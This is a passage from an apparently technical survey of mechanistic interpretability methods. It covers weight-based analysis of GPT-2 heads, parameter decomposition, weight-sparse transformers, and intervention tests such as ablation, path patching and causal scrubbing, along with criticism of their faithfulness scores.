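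Elhage and colleagues later found that a bug in the diagram of composition scores had made the network look closer to the minimal algorithm than it was. Their software had multiplied the matrices in a different cyclic order, which changes the Frobenius norm but not the eigenvalues. The resulting quantity happened to respond strongly to the connection between an induction head and a previous-token head while filtering out other kinds of composition. The corrected diagram still contains that connection, but it also shows two of the induction heads reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

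### Copy suppression in head 10.7

GPT-2 small has MLP layers and layer normalisation, so the equations for a one-layer model do not carry over directly. McDougall and colleagues made two adjustments to study head 10.7. They used the output of the first MLP layer in place of the token embedding, because later layers of GPT-2 small seem to rely on it more. (Deleting the original embedding from the stream after that layer even lowered the average loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.) For the query, they used the unembedding vector of the token that the model is currently predicting. The two expanded matrices are then

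$$W_UW_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_UW_{QK}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

If the head suppresses copying, the diagonal entries of the OV matrix should be strongly negative, and the largest entry in each row of the QK matrix should be on the diagonal.

| Check on head 10.7 | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The attended token is among the ten it suppresses most | weights | 84.7% of the vocabulary |
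| A predicted token gives its highest attention score to itself | weights | 95.7% of the vocabulary |
| The attended token is among the ten it suppresses most | web text, where attention exceeds 10% | 78.2% of token pairs |
| Effect that survives when only copy suppression remains | ablation on web text | 76.9% |
| Effect that survives when the predicted token's direction alone sets the attention | ablation on web text | 25% |

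The tokens that the head suppresses least are mostly function words such as "of" and "the". The QK result needed a control because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. The head might match any similar vectors, and so respond to the current word rather than the word the model predicts next. McDougall and colleagues repeated the test with the current word's embedding as the query, and the match was much weaker. One of the IOI circuit's duplicate-token heads showed the opposite pattern, as its role would suggest.

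The 76.9% comes from an ablation informed by the weights. McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and within that output they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's logit. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The share explained is

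$$1-\frac{\overline{D}_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head's direct effect removed}}},$$

where each $\overline{D}$ is an average over web text.

The 76.9% figure looks less decisive next to the paper's other tests. The same procedure preserves more than half the effect of many other late heads, including heads that do not suppress copying, so zero is the wrong baseline for 76.9%, although head 10.7 does score highest. The result also depends on the metric. Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's effect when measured by the average change in the model's loss, but only 45% when measured by the average size of that change, regardless of sign.

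The ablation also takes the head's attention pattern as given. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the pattern using only the direction of the predicted token, they recovered the 25% in the table. Including related words and fitting two numbers for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. Something else in the query also affects the head's attention, and McDougall and colleagues do not know what it represents. The description of the output should also be broader, because the token that the head suppresses most is often only related to the attended one, such as "prison" when the head attends to "prisons". The weights therefore support the general description of head 10.7 well, but not a full account of when it acts.

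### Writing the weights by hand

A more demanding test of a description is to write new weights from it and see whether they do the same job. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this for the ten curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each of these neurons responds to curves at a particular orientation.

Researchers who read the weights concluded that early neurons detect edges, the following layers combine edges into lines and gentle curves, and the curve detectors combine those. At each step, a neuron has positive weights from neurons that detect simpler shapes lying along the tangent of its own shape. Neurons in the same family repeat one pattern at different rotations, so a researcher who understands one understands most of the rest. This regularity allowed a small Python program to fill in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers,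 about 50,000 parameters. The program's author chose the values without looking at the original ones.

Cammarata and colleagues then showed synthetic curves to both sets of detectors. Across a range of radii and orientations, the hand-written neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did. However, they handled colours and textures less well, so the description leaves out part of what the trained detectors do on photographs.

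This resemblance shows only that the described mechanism is enough to detect curves, because networks with different weights can behave alike, as networks A and B did on every input. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) nonetheless concludes from the resemblance that the description accurately reflects how the trained circuit is organised. The better reason to think InceptionV1 uses the mechanism is that the researchers found it in the trained weights. A stricter test would be to install the hand-written weights in InceptionV1 and check whether the network still classifies photographs correctly.

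Later work has also questioned whether single neurons are the right parts to describe. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors for orientations that fall between those the neurons cover. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats the whole family of curve detectors as one group of directions that covers every orientation continuously. This explains why some curve neurons respond the same way when a curve is rotated by 180 degrees, since they read a component of the group that this rotation leaves unchanged. A hand-written copy of the neurons could match their responses and still miss this structure.

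### What stands in the way in larger networks

Different weights can compute the same function for reasons that have nothing to do with the mechanism. Since the residual stream is only a channel between layers, we can rotate it by any rotation $R$, provided that every matrix that writes to it or reads from it rotates too. All the individual weights change, but the expanded OV matrix does not:

$$(W_UR^\top)(RW_{OV}R^\top)(RW_E)=W_UW_{OV}W_E.$$

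This is another reason to work with expanded matrices. They still leave some ambiguity, because several heads can share a function. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may have a weight of zero for a pair of tokens just because another head already handles that pair. A small entry in one head's matrix therefore does not show that the pair has no effect in the network.

The expanded matrices also cover inputs that never occur. A head's OV matrix might copy "store" perfectly while its QK matrix prevents it from ever attending to "store", and a count over the vocabulary would still include that token. The calculation also uses clean vectors for single tokens, whereas a real residual stream carries context as well. McDougall and colleagues measured the difference for head 10.7 by reducing its real keys to their single-token part. On text where the head was most useful, attention to the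 important tokens averaged 0.21, and this reduction lowered it by a median of 0.09. The clean vectors therefore miss a good part of what determines the head's attention.

Nonlinear functions are a bigger obstacle. Layer normalisation is the easier case, because it mostly rescales the stream by a factor that depends on the input, and researchers can fold the rest into neighbouring weights. MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, are harder. Suppose a hidden unit outputs $a-b$ when this is positive and zero otherwise. Raising $a$ from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the output if $b$ is 0, but adds nothing if $b$ is 5. Because the effect of $a$ depends on $b$, researchers cannot multiply together the matrices on either side of the unit, as they can with a head's $W_O$ and $W_V$. They can still read from the weights which tokens push the unit up and, in the last layer,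 which logits it affects.

One way round the problem is to build networks with a different kind of MLP. A *bilinear* layer replaces the usual nonlinear function with a product of two linear ones,

$$g(x)=(Wx)\odot(Vx),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The effect of one input still depends on the others, but fixed numbers, $B_{kij}=W_{ki}V_{kj}$, now describe that dependence completely. For any output direction $u$, the layer computes

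$$u\cdot g(x)=x^\top Q\,x=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2,$$

where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix built from the weights, and $e_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. For example, a unit that multiplies $x_1+x_2$ by $x_1-x_2$ computes $x_1^2-x_2^2$. The eigenvectors are the two input directions, with eigenvalues 1 and −1, and they show that the unit compares the sizes of the two inputs.

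Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, applied this decomposition to toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. In each setting, a small number of eigenvectors carried interpretable structure. The paper reports that bilinear layers perform competitively and recommends them as a replacement for current MLPs. But the method requires a model trained with these layers from the start, so it cannot check an explanation of GPT-2 small. Training also affects how readable the weights are. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) found that penalising large weights and adding noise made the features easier to interpret.

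Bilinear layers do not solve *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share directions. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a 50-layer transformer, where the layers before layer 25 contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Under superposition, a single weight contributes to many unrelated features.

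Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how often a short rule can describe the role of a single MLP weight. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a rule for those places. The rule counted if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. Such a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary model, 0.4% of the sampled weights had a rule that held up reliably on new text, and in a second ordinary model 1.5% did. In two models whose training had forced almost all the weights to zero, the figures were 9.6% and 15% of the remaining weights.

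## Splitting or thinning the weights into testable parts

If only 0.4% of the weights in an ordinary model have a role that a short rule can describe, single weights are probably the wrong unit to explain. Researchers have tried two ways around this problem. In parameter decomposition, they split the weights of an already trained network into pieces that each cover many entries, hoping that each piece will carry one mechanism. In weight-sparse training, they train a new network in which nearly every weight is zero, so few connections are left to explain.

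### Three conditions on the pieces

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat all of a network's weight matrices as one long list of numbers, $\theta^*$, and look for components $P_1,\dots,P_C$ of the same length that add up to it. Because each component covers the whole network, it can capture a mechanism that spans several layers. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, changing the weights along it should change the output on inputs that call for that fact, and deleting it should make no difference on any other input.

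Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains the components to meet three conditions. The first is *reconstruction of the weights*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}}=\mathrm{MSE}\Big(\theta^*,\ \sum_{c}P_c\Big),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. Braun and colleagues call this condition faithfulness, but they point out that it is stricter than the behavioural faithfulness of a circuit. Components that add up to the original weights must together behave like the network, whereas networks A and B behaved identically with different weights.

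The second condition is that the network should need few components on any one input. Testing every combination of components would take far too many runs, so APD uses gradients to estimate how much each one contributed to the output. It adds up the $k$ components with the largest contributions, runs the network with only those weights, $\kappa(x)$, and trains the result to match the full network's output:

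$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{few}}=D\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),\,f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference. In some experiments the hidden activations have to match too, since the components could otherwise learn to reach the right output by a different computation.

The third condition is simplicity. A matrix of rank one reads one direction and writes one direction, and a matrix of higher rank does several such things at once. APD penalises the active components for using more ranks or more layers than they need:

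$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simple}}=\sum_{c\ \text{active}}\ \sum_{l,m}\lambda_{c,l,m}^{\,p},\qquad 0<p<1,$$

where $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ are the singular values of component $c$ in layer $l$.

A matrix that copies two inputs shows why all three conditions are needed. Here are two ways to split it:

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}=\tfrac12\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

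Both splits reconstruct the matrix exactly, and every piece has rank one. Now suppose that only one of the inputs is ever nonzero at a time. On (1, 0), the first split needs only its first piece. The second split needs both, because its pieces give (½, ½) and (½, −½). The second condition therefore favours the first split. (It would also accept the whole matrix as a single component, but that has rank two, so the simplicity condition counts against it.)

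If the data had consisted of (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead, the second split would have been selected. The pieces depend on the training inputs as well as the weights, so a decomposition loses some of the generality that makes the weights attractive.

### A mistaken ground truth

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. The first compressed its inputs into a layer with fewer dimensions and then reconstructed them. The second, a model of *compressed computation*, seemed to compute more nonlinear functions than it had neurons. The third extended compressed computation over several layers. In all three, APD's components matched the expected mechanisms up to a small error.

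Contrary to expectation, the second network was probably not computing more functions than it had neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) traced its good performance to training targets that accidentally mixed a little of the other inputs into each output. The network beat simple baselines by fitting this mixture, and its advantage shrank as the amount of mixing did.

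APD's components may still describe how the network treats each input, so this does not refute the method. But the test was supposed to show that APD recovers a known mechanism, and it instead recovered a description that the researchers already held and that probably doesn't fit the network. Even with a tiny network that researchers trained themselves, a "known" mechanism can easily be a guess based on what the network was trained to do.

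### Removing pieces at random

Keeping only the top few components can also mislead, because the effects of the deleted components can cancel. Suppose one component adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, so both look unnecessary, although each has a large effect. One of the developers of parameter decomposition raised this problem in a comment on Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026). With enough parts to choose from, a search can find deletions whose errors cancel and so produce almost any result.

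Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey's stochastic parameter decomposition (2025) deals with this by removing components partially and at random. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, summarise the approach. Each component is a rank-one matrix, and a second network estimates its importance $g$ at each token, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the component by

$$m=g+(1-g)\,\xi,$$

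where $\xi$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and requires the network's output to stay the same. A component with importance 1 always stays on. One with importance 0 can take any strength, so the two components in the example could end up at 0.8 and 0.3. They would then change the output by 2.5, and training would have to stop treating them as unimportant.

A 2026 version also searches for the worst combination of strengths. The search must use one combination for a whole batch, because if it could use a new one for every input, it could exploit noise to make even a correct decomposition fail.

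These tests are stricter, but they have been hard to scale. The paper that introduced the adversarial version demonstrated it on a four-layer language model. Cao and colleagues applied it to single matrices in larger models, then gave a language model five text excerpts, four of which activated the same component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The judge was right 20% of the time for Gemma-2-2B, the same as guessing, and 22% for Qwen-3-8B. With Cao and colleagues' own method, it was right 62% and 57% of the time. Cao and colleagues were testing a competing method, and some settings affected its scores. Counting only tokens where a component's importance exceeded 0.1 raised the adversarial method's score on GPT-2 small from 37% to 53%, but its scores on the larger models stayed low.

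### Components of GPT-2 small

Cao and colleagues call their method activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). It replaces the output of a weight matrix $W$ at token $t$ with

$$\hat y_t=\sum_c g_{t,c}\,(v_c^\top x_t)\,u_c,$$

where $v_c$ is the direction that component $c$ reads, $u_c$ is the direction it writes, and the gate $g_{t,c}$ is either 0 or 1. The gates come from a sparse autoencoder trained at the same time, so each component switches on with one feature of the residual stream. Training asks the active components to reproduce the matrix's output and the autoencoder to reproduce the activations.

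| Method | Must the pieces add up to the weights? | What the active pieces must reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| APD | yes, approximately | the network's output, with only the top few pieces on |
| Stochastic and adversarial versions | yes, approximately | the network's output, under random or worst-case partial removals |
| ASPD | no | the output of the matrix itself |

ASPD drops APD's first condition. Cao and colleagues tried adding that condition to a method similar to theirs, but it lowered most of the scores, and they left it out.

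One decomposition of GPT-2 small splits each of its 72 attention and MLP matrices into 6,144 components, for a total of 442,368. On average, 32 components per matrix are active at each token. The components of one attention matrix together contain 16 times as many numbers as the matrix itself, so many different decompositions could fit about equally well.

The main case study follows the IOI circuit on a single prompt about Mary and John. In S-inhibition head 8.6, two components account for much of the attention from "to" to the second "John". One is a component of the query matrix that is active on prepositions, and the other is a component of the key matrix that is active on names and pronouns, more strongly when they occur for the second time. When Cao and colleagues subtracted both from the model's weights and recomputed the head's attention, most of its attention to the second "John"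 disappeared.

They also traced where the head gets its information. Components of its value matrix read from a duplicate-name component in head 3.0 and an induction component in head 5.5, consistent with the published circuit. They used new text, including hand-written passages that repeat both a name and a noun, to check the claim that the value components respond more to repeated names.

The removal is direct evidence that these directions in the weights matter to the head's attention. However, Cao and colleagues measured its effect on the attention pattern, which doesn't show how much the model's preference for "Mary" depends on the pair. The removal is weaker evidence that the pair is a part of the network. When components add up to the weights, deleting one leaves the others unchanged. ASPD instead subtracts a matrix that it learned by imitating outputs, and this subtraction is possible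 for any matrix of the right size, whether or not it is a part of the network. The real weights also have no gates, so the subtraction affects tokens where the component was supposed to be off.

In a separate test, Cao and colleagues deleted components chosen for their effect on one feature of a matrix's output. For GPT-2 small, the change was about three times as concentrated on that feature as when they deleted random components, but only 4% of the total change fell on it.

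Cao and colleagues list several limits of the IOI analysis. Head 5.5 has a component for "token after a name" but none for "token after John", and they found no component specific to "Mary" in name-mover head 9.6. Many components look alike, and Cao and colleagues cannot explain why only some of them matter.

The missing "Mary" component is a serious gap. The strongest component Cao and colleagues found in the name mover's value matrix responds to female names and leads the head to favour them over male ones. This component favours "Mary" over "John", but it cannot distinguish between two women's names. GPT-2 small handles random names, so the decomposition has missed at least part of how the head copies a name. Cao and colleagues also started from the published circuit and looked for components that fit each head's role, so their results' agreement with it is not independent confirmation.

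### Training with most weights at zero

The other approach is to train a model whose weights are mostly zero, which avoids having to choose a decomposition. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. The models started dense and became sparser over the first half of training. In the sparsest ones, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many channels.

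To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. They then trained a switch for every *node*, meaning a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. Training minimised the task error plus the number of nodes left on, to find the smallest circuit that reaches a given accuracy. Each deleted node is fixed at its average value over the training data. The *edges* of the circuit are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

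One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive after either kind of opening quote, so it detects quotes. Another is positive after a double quote and negative after a single one, so it records the type.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value.
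3. The query at the last token is roughly constant, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type forward. A positive value raises the logit of the double quote, and a negative value raises that of the single quote.

The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have only 41 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found the circuit from the weights without knowing the task. They are less optimistic about a nested-bracket-counting circuit, whose six channels have 283 edges.

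The bracket circuit measures nesting depth by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding tokens. This led to the prediction that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket where it needs two, and the full model does make this mistake.

Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with a similar loss on the training data. Deleting a circuit's nodes from the full sparse model severely damaged its performance. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

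### What the pruning can miss

Gao and colleagues say their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by swapping activations. Nodes with the same claimed meaning were interchangeable in some tasks but not in others. Replacing the supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from random text also hurt the circuits' performance much more than replacing them with averages. Gao and colleagues defend using averages by arguing that unusual activations should hurt a circuit far more often than they help it.

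Drori gives reasons to doubt that defence. He trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. He then used the pruning method to look for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. The method found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. The nonsense circuit's larger size is somewhat reassuring, but the method still found a circuit for a task the model was never trained to do.

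The circuits for real tasks had problems too. In the full model, one head attended strongly from the last token to the person's name. In the pruned circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly and still worked, because the only values left for it to copy were large on names. Some nodes changed meaning, such as one that responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the circuit.

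The most informative test used sentences with two people, where the correct pronoun matches the first person's gender. Drori pruned on sentences that paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong. Those circuits therefore relied on a rule that the full model does not use, and which rule a circuit relied on depended on the random seed.

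Drori replaced deleted nodes with zeros because this gave smaller circuits, but he thinks averages might have been less misleading. His results count against the pruning method, and they don't settle whether sparse training is a good idea. The nine weights in the string-closing circuit are in the model, and anyone can read them, but the claim that the rest of the model plays no part is doubtful.

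Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid that step because they neither choose a task nor prune. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models had a rule that held up on new text. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds mainly to numbers, and the language model wrote a separate rule for each of its nine input weights. Several of these rules distinguished one-, two- and three-digit numbers. But the rules rarely involved more than two or three neighbouring tokens, and none tracked whether the text was inside an open string, as the whole string-closing circuit does, so knowing when each weight matters would not have been enough to find that circuit. The share of weights with a rule that held up also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although it was always higher for the sparse models.

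### From sparse models to dense ones

A circuit found in a sparse model may not exist in the dense models people use. Sparse training penalises the overlap between features that dense models are thought to rely on, so it may lead to different mechanisms. Gao and colleagues offer some evidence of similarity, but only in behaviour. Sparse and dense models predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts.

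Their more direct attempt uses *bridges*, which translate between the activations of a dense model and a sparse model at every layer. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together so that a run could start in one model, switch to the other and finish there with nearly the same predictions. Then they changed a single channel in the sparse model, which records the type of quote, and used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect in the expected direction.

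The bridge experiments show that the dense model has a direction that influences its choice of quote. They do not show that the dense model computes the quote type with two neurons and one head, because the bridges match activations between layers and do not constrain the dense weights. The sparse model was also trained to imitate this particular dense model, so a match here provides little evidence about sparse models trained on their own.

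The bracket circuit averages over the context, so long lists should mislead it. This prediction can be tested on dense models without a bridge. Gao and colleagues found that long lists also mislead dense models of similar ability, as we would expect if those models average over the context too. But other ways of tracking depth might also fail on long lists. Settling the question would require finding the averaging head in a dense model and checking its weights.

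## Testing an explanation by intervention

Researchers can test a circuit in an ordinary dense model without retraining the model or splitting its weights. They change some activations while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes as the explanation implies. Most of the evidence for the IOI circuit comes from experiments like this. The results depend on what replaces the original activations and how much of the network the change reaches.

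### What replaces an activation

*Zero ablation* sets a component's activation to zero, *mean ablation* sets it to its average over a set of inputs, and *resampling ablation* sets it to its value on another input chosen at random. Suppose a network is always correct, and one of its components outputs 12 on half of all inputs and 8 on the other half. The next layer subtracts 10, so the network outputs 2 or −2.

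| Ablation | Replacement | Answer | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10 | 104 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Resampling | 12 or 8 | 2 or −2, at random | 8 |

Each ablation removes the information about which answer is right. Zero ablation also removes the constant 10 that the next layer relies on, which accounts for nearly all of its error. Resampling has twice the error of mean ablation because half the time it supplies the wrong answer at full strength.

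*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling. When researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that its activation carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network would work without it. Replacing the activation with its value on a random input breaks its link to the current input but keeps it within the component's normal range. The component's average activation, by contrast, may be a value that never occurs, like the 10 in the table.

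Other options include adding random noise to the activation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, replace the activation with the constant that reduces the model's performance least. They report that this method is better than earlier ones at locating the components involved in recalling facts.

### Patching a single path

Replacing a head's output changes the input of every later component that reads it. *Path patching* changes the input of one chosen receiver only. Since the residual stream is a sum, the researcher can swap a single term in the receiver's copy of it:

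$$\mathrm{input}_r=\mathrm{stream}_r(x)-\mathrm{out}_s(x)+\mathrm{out}_s(x').$$

Here $s$ is the sending head, $r$ is the receiver, $x$ is the original sentence and $x'$ is the altered one. The researcher computes the receiver's output on this input, then runs the rest of the model from there.

For example, the sender could be S-inhibition head 8.6 and the receiver the queries of name mover 9.9. The name mover's keys and values still come from the original sentence, so any change in the logits measures head 8.6's effect through those queries. Wang and colleagues also let the change pass through MLP layers to the receiver. They therefore treat the MLP layers as part of the connections between heads and make no claim about what those layers compute.

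*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) distinguishes between ablating a node (a component's whole output), an edge (what one component sends to another) and a complete path from input to output. Ablating complete paths allows the most precise tests, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing all of them is often impractical.

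### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how well the model still does the task. If $m$ is the measure, such as the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John", the faithfulness of circuit $C$ in model $M$ is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the result after ablating every component. Suppose the full model scores 4, the circuit scores 3.2 and the fully ablated model scores 2. The faithfulness is then 1.2/2, or 60%. Dividing 3.2 by 4 would give 80%, but this credits the circuit with performance that survives without it.

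Wang and colleagues' score of 87% for the IOI circuit is a plain ratio of this kind. The difference is probably small here, because a model with no information about the names should favour neither on average.

Errors can cancel in this score, as they can in parameter decomposition. Suppose the name movers add 5 to the logit difference and the negative name movers subtract 1.5, for a total of 3.5. A circuit that omits the negative name movers and 30% of the name movers' effect also reaches 3.5, so it scores 100% despite both omissions.

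Wang and colleagues therefore added two further criteria. A circuit is *complete* if it contains everything the model uses for the task, including parts that do the same job. To test this, they removed the same set of components $K$ from both the circuit and the full model, and compared the results:

$$m(C\setminus K)\approx m(M\setminus K)\quad\text{for every }K\subseteq C.$$

A model might have a name mover and a backup, either of which can produce a logit difference of 3. A circuit containing only the name mover would be perfectly faithful. But removing the name mover from both the circuit and the model reduces the circuit's score to 0 while the model still scores 3, so the circuit is incomplete.

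A circuit is *minimal* if every component in it matters in some situation. Removing the backup has no effect while the name mover is present, but it lowers the score from 3 to 0 once the name mover is gone, so the backup belongs in the circuit.

The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, too many to test one by one. Wang and colleagues tested random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the circuit did reasonably well, but when they searched for the worst subsets, they found some for which the circuit and the model behaved very differently. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns similar criteria into statistical tests and applies them to six published circuits. In two of them, removing 20% of the edges had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

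Backup heads also occur outside the IOI task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which a later layer appears to compensate when researchers ablate an attention layer. As a result, a head's direct contribution to the logits matches the damage from removing it less closely than one would expect. A small drop after ablating a head is therefore poor evidence that the head does nothing in the intact model.

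### Causal scrubbing on two small networks

These criteria test which parts belong to a circuit. *Causal scrubbing* also tests what each part represents. An explanation implies that some activations are interchangeable, and the method makes as many of those exchanges as it can at the same time:

1. Pick a reference input at random. The network's final output has to match the correct answer for this input.
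2. For each component that feeds the output and has a role in the explanation, draw another input on which the variable it stands for has the same value.
3. Treat each drawn input as the new reference, and repeat the procedure for the components further back until it reaches the network's inputs.
4. Give components with no role in the explanation their activations on random inputs.
5. Run the network with these mixed activations, measure its loss, and average over many reference inputs.

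Networks A and B both add three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The explanation being tested is that the first hidden unit holds $a+b$ and the second holds $c$. This is true of A, but B's units hold $a$ and $b+c$. The reference input is (1, 2, 3), so the correct answer is 6. We also need an input with the same $a+b$ for the first unit, such as (0, 3, 7), and one with the same $c$ for the second, such as (4, 5, 3).

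| Network | First unit, on (0, 3, 7) | Second unit, on (4, 5, 3) | Output (correct: 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The procedure then goes back one more step. Under the explanation, $c$ has no role in the first unit, and $a$ and $b$ have none in the second, so their values there can come from any input. A's weights in those places are zero, so it still outputs 6. In B, the 5 inside the second unit becomes some other random digit.

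If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, A is always right after scrubbing, while B is right 10% of the time, with a mean squared error of 16.5. Redwood Research reports results for its parenthesis model on a scale where the intact model's loss is 100% and the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs is 0%. Shuffling the answers here gives an error of 49.5, so B recovers 67% of the performance even though the explanation puts $b$ in the wrong unit. The percentage therefore doesn't measure how much of the explanation is true.

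Now suppose that $b$ is 0 in all the data. Then both networks hold $a$ in the first unit and $c$ in the second, and $a+b$ equals $a$. Every exchange leaves the output correct, so both networks score 100%. Redwood Research lists this as a limit of the method. If two features always coincide in the data, they permit the same exchanges, and if they coincide most of the time, confusing them lowers the score only slightly. To tell A from B, we would need to test an input where $b$ is not 0 or check the first unit's weight on $b$, which is 1 in A and 0 in B.

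### Parentheses and induction

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The main claim was that three attention heads send the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds. The third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.

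The explanation recovered 88% of the performance with added detail about where the first two heads get their information, 84% with added detail about the third head instead, and 72% with both. More specific claims permit more exchanges, so the test has more chances to find a mistake.

In an earlier version of the main claim, the first two heads checked only for equal numbers, and the claim scored 88%. Adding the check on the first parenthesis raised the score to 93%. No one could tell from the 88% score which part was missing, or that it was so simple.

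The 72% is also misleadingly high. The scrubbed model's loss was 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57. The scrubbed model still classified 82% of the strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss was high because it was often confident when wrong, which this measure penalizes heavily.

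A companion post, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tests the standard explanation of induction in a two-layer model without MLP layers. In that explanation, an induction head takes its queries and values directly from the token embeddings and its keys from a previous-token head. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on other text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The score for each version of the explanation is the share of this increase that it avoids.

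| Version of the explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also reads other first-layer heads, with their attention unrelated to the text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads run unaltered for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
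| For queries, three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard account's score fell to 35% when the researchers scrubbed everything together. Testing its claims separately would have made it look fairly good, at least for the keys and values. The researchers preferred the final version to the one that scored 91% because the final version makes a more definite claim about the first layer. These scores are not comparable with those for the parenthesis model, where 0% means shuffled answers rather than scrambled induction heads.

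### Disagreement over the scores

A high score can also be misleading for reasons other than coinciding features. If an explanation leaves out heads that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers, scrubbing those heads can make up for other omissions. Scrubbing can also reduce harmful noise. If two noise terms always rise and fall together and each has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 4. Drawing them from separate inputs lowers it to 2, which can improve the scrubbed model's performance and make the explanation look more accurate than it is.

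The method also exchanges activations between two inputs only when the variable has exactly the same value on both, so it suits categories better than continuous quantities. It needs enough data to find such pairs. For example, an explanation that depends on a particular name at three particular positions might apply to only one passage in a large collection of web text. Redwood Research proposed catching omissions by letting an adversary add to an explanation whatever details change its score most.

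Some of the sharpest criticism came from the method's own developers, in comments below the post. One wrote a few months later that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%, but the tests had given much lower scores. He suggested judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

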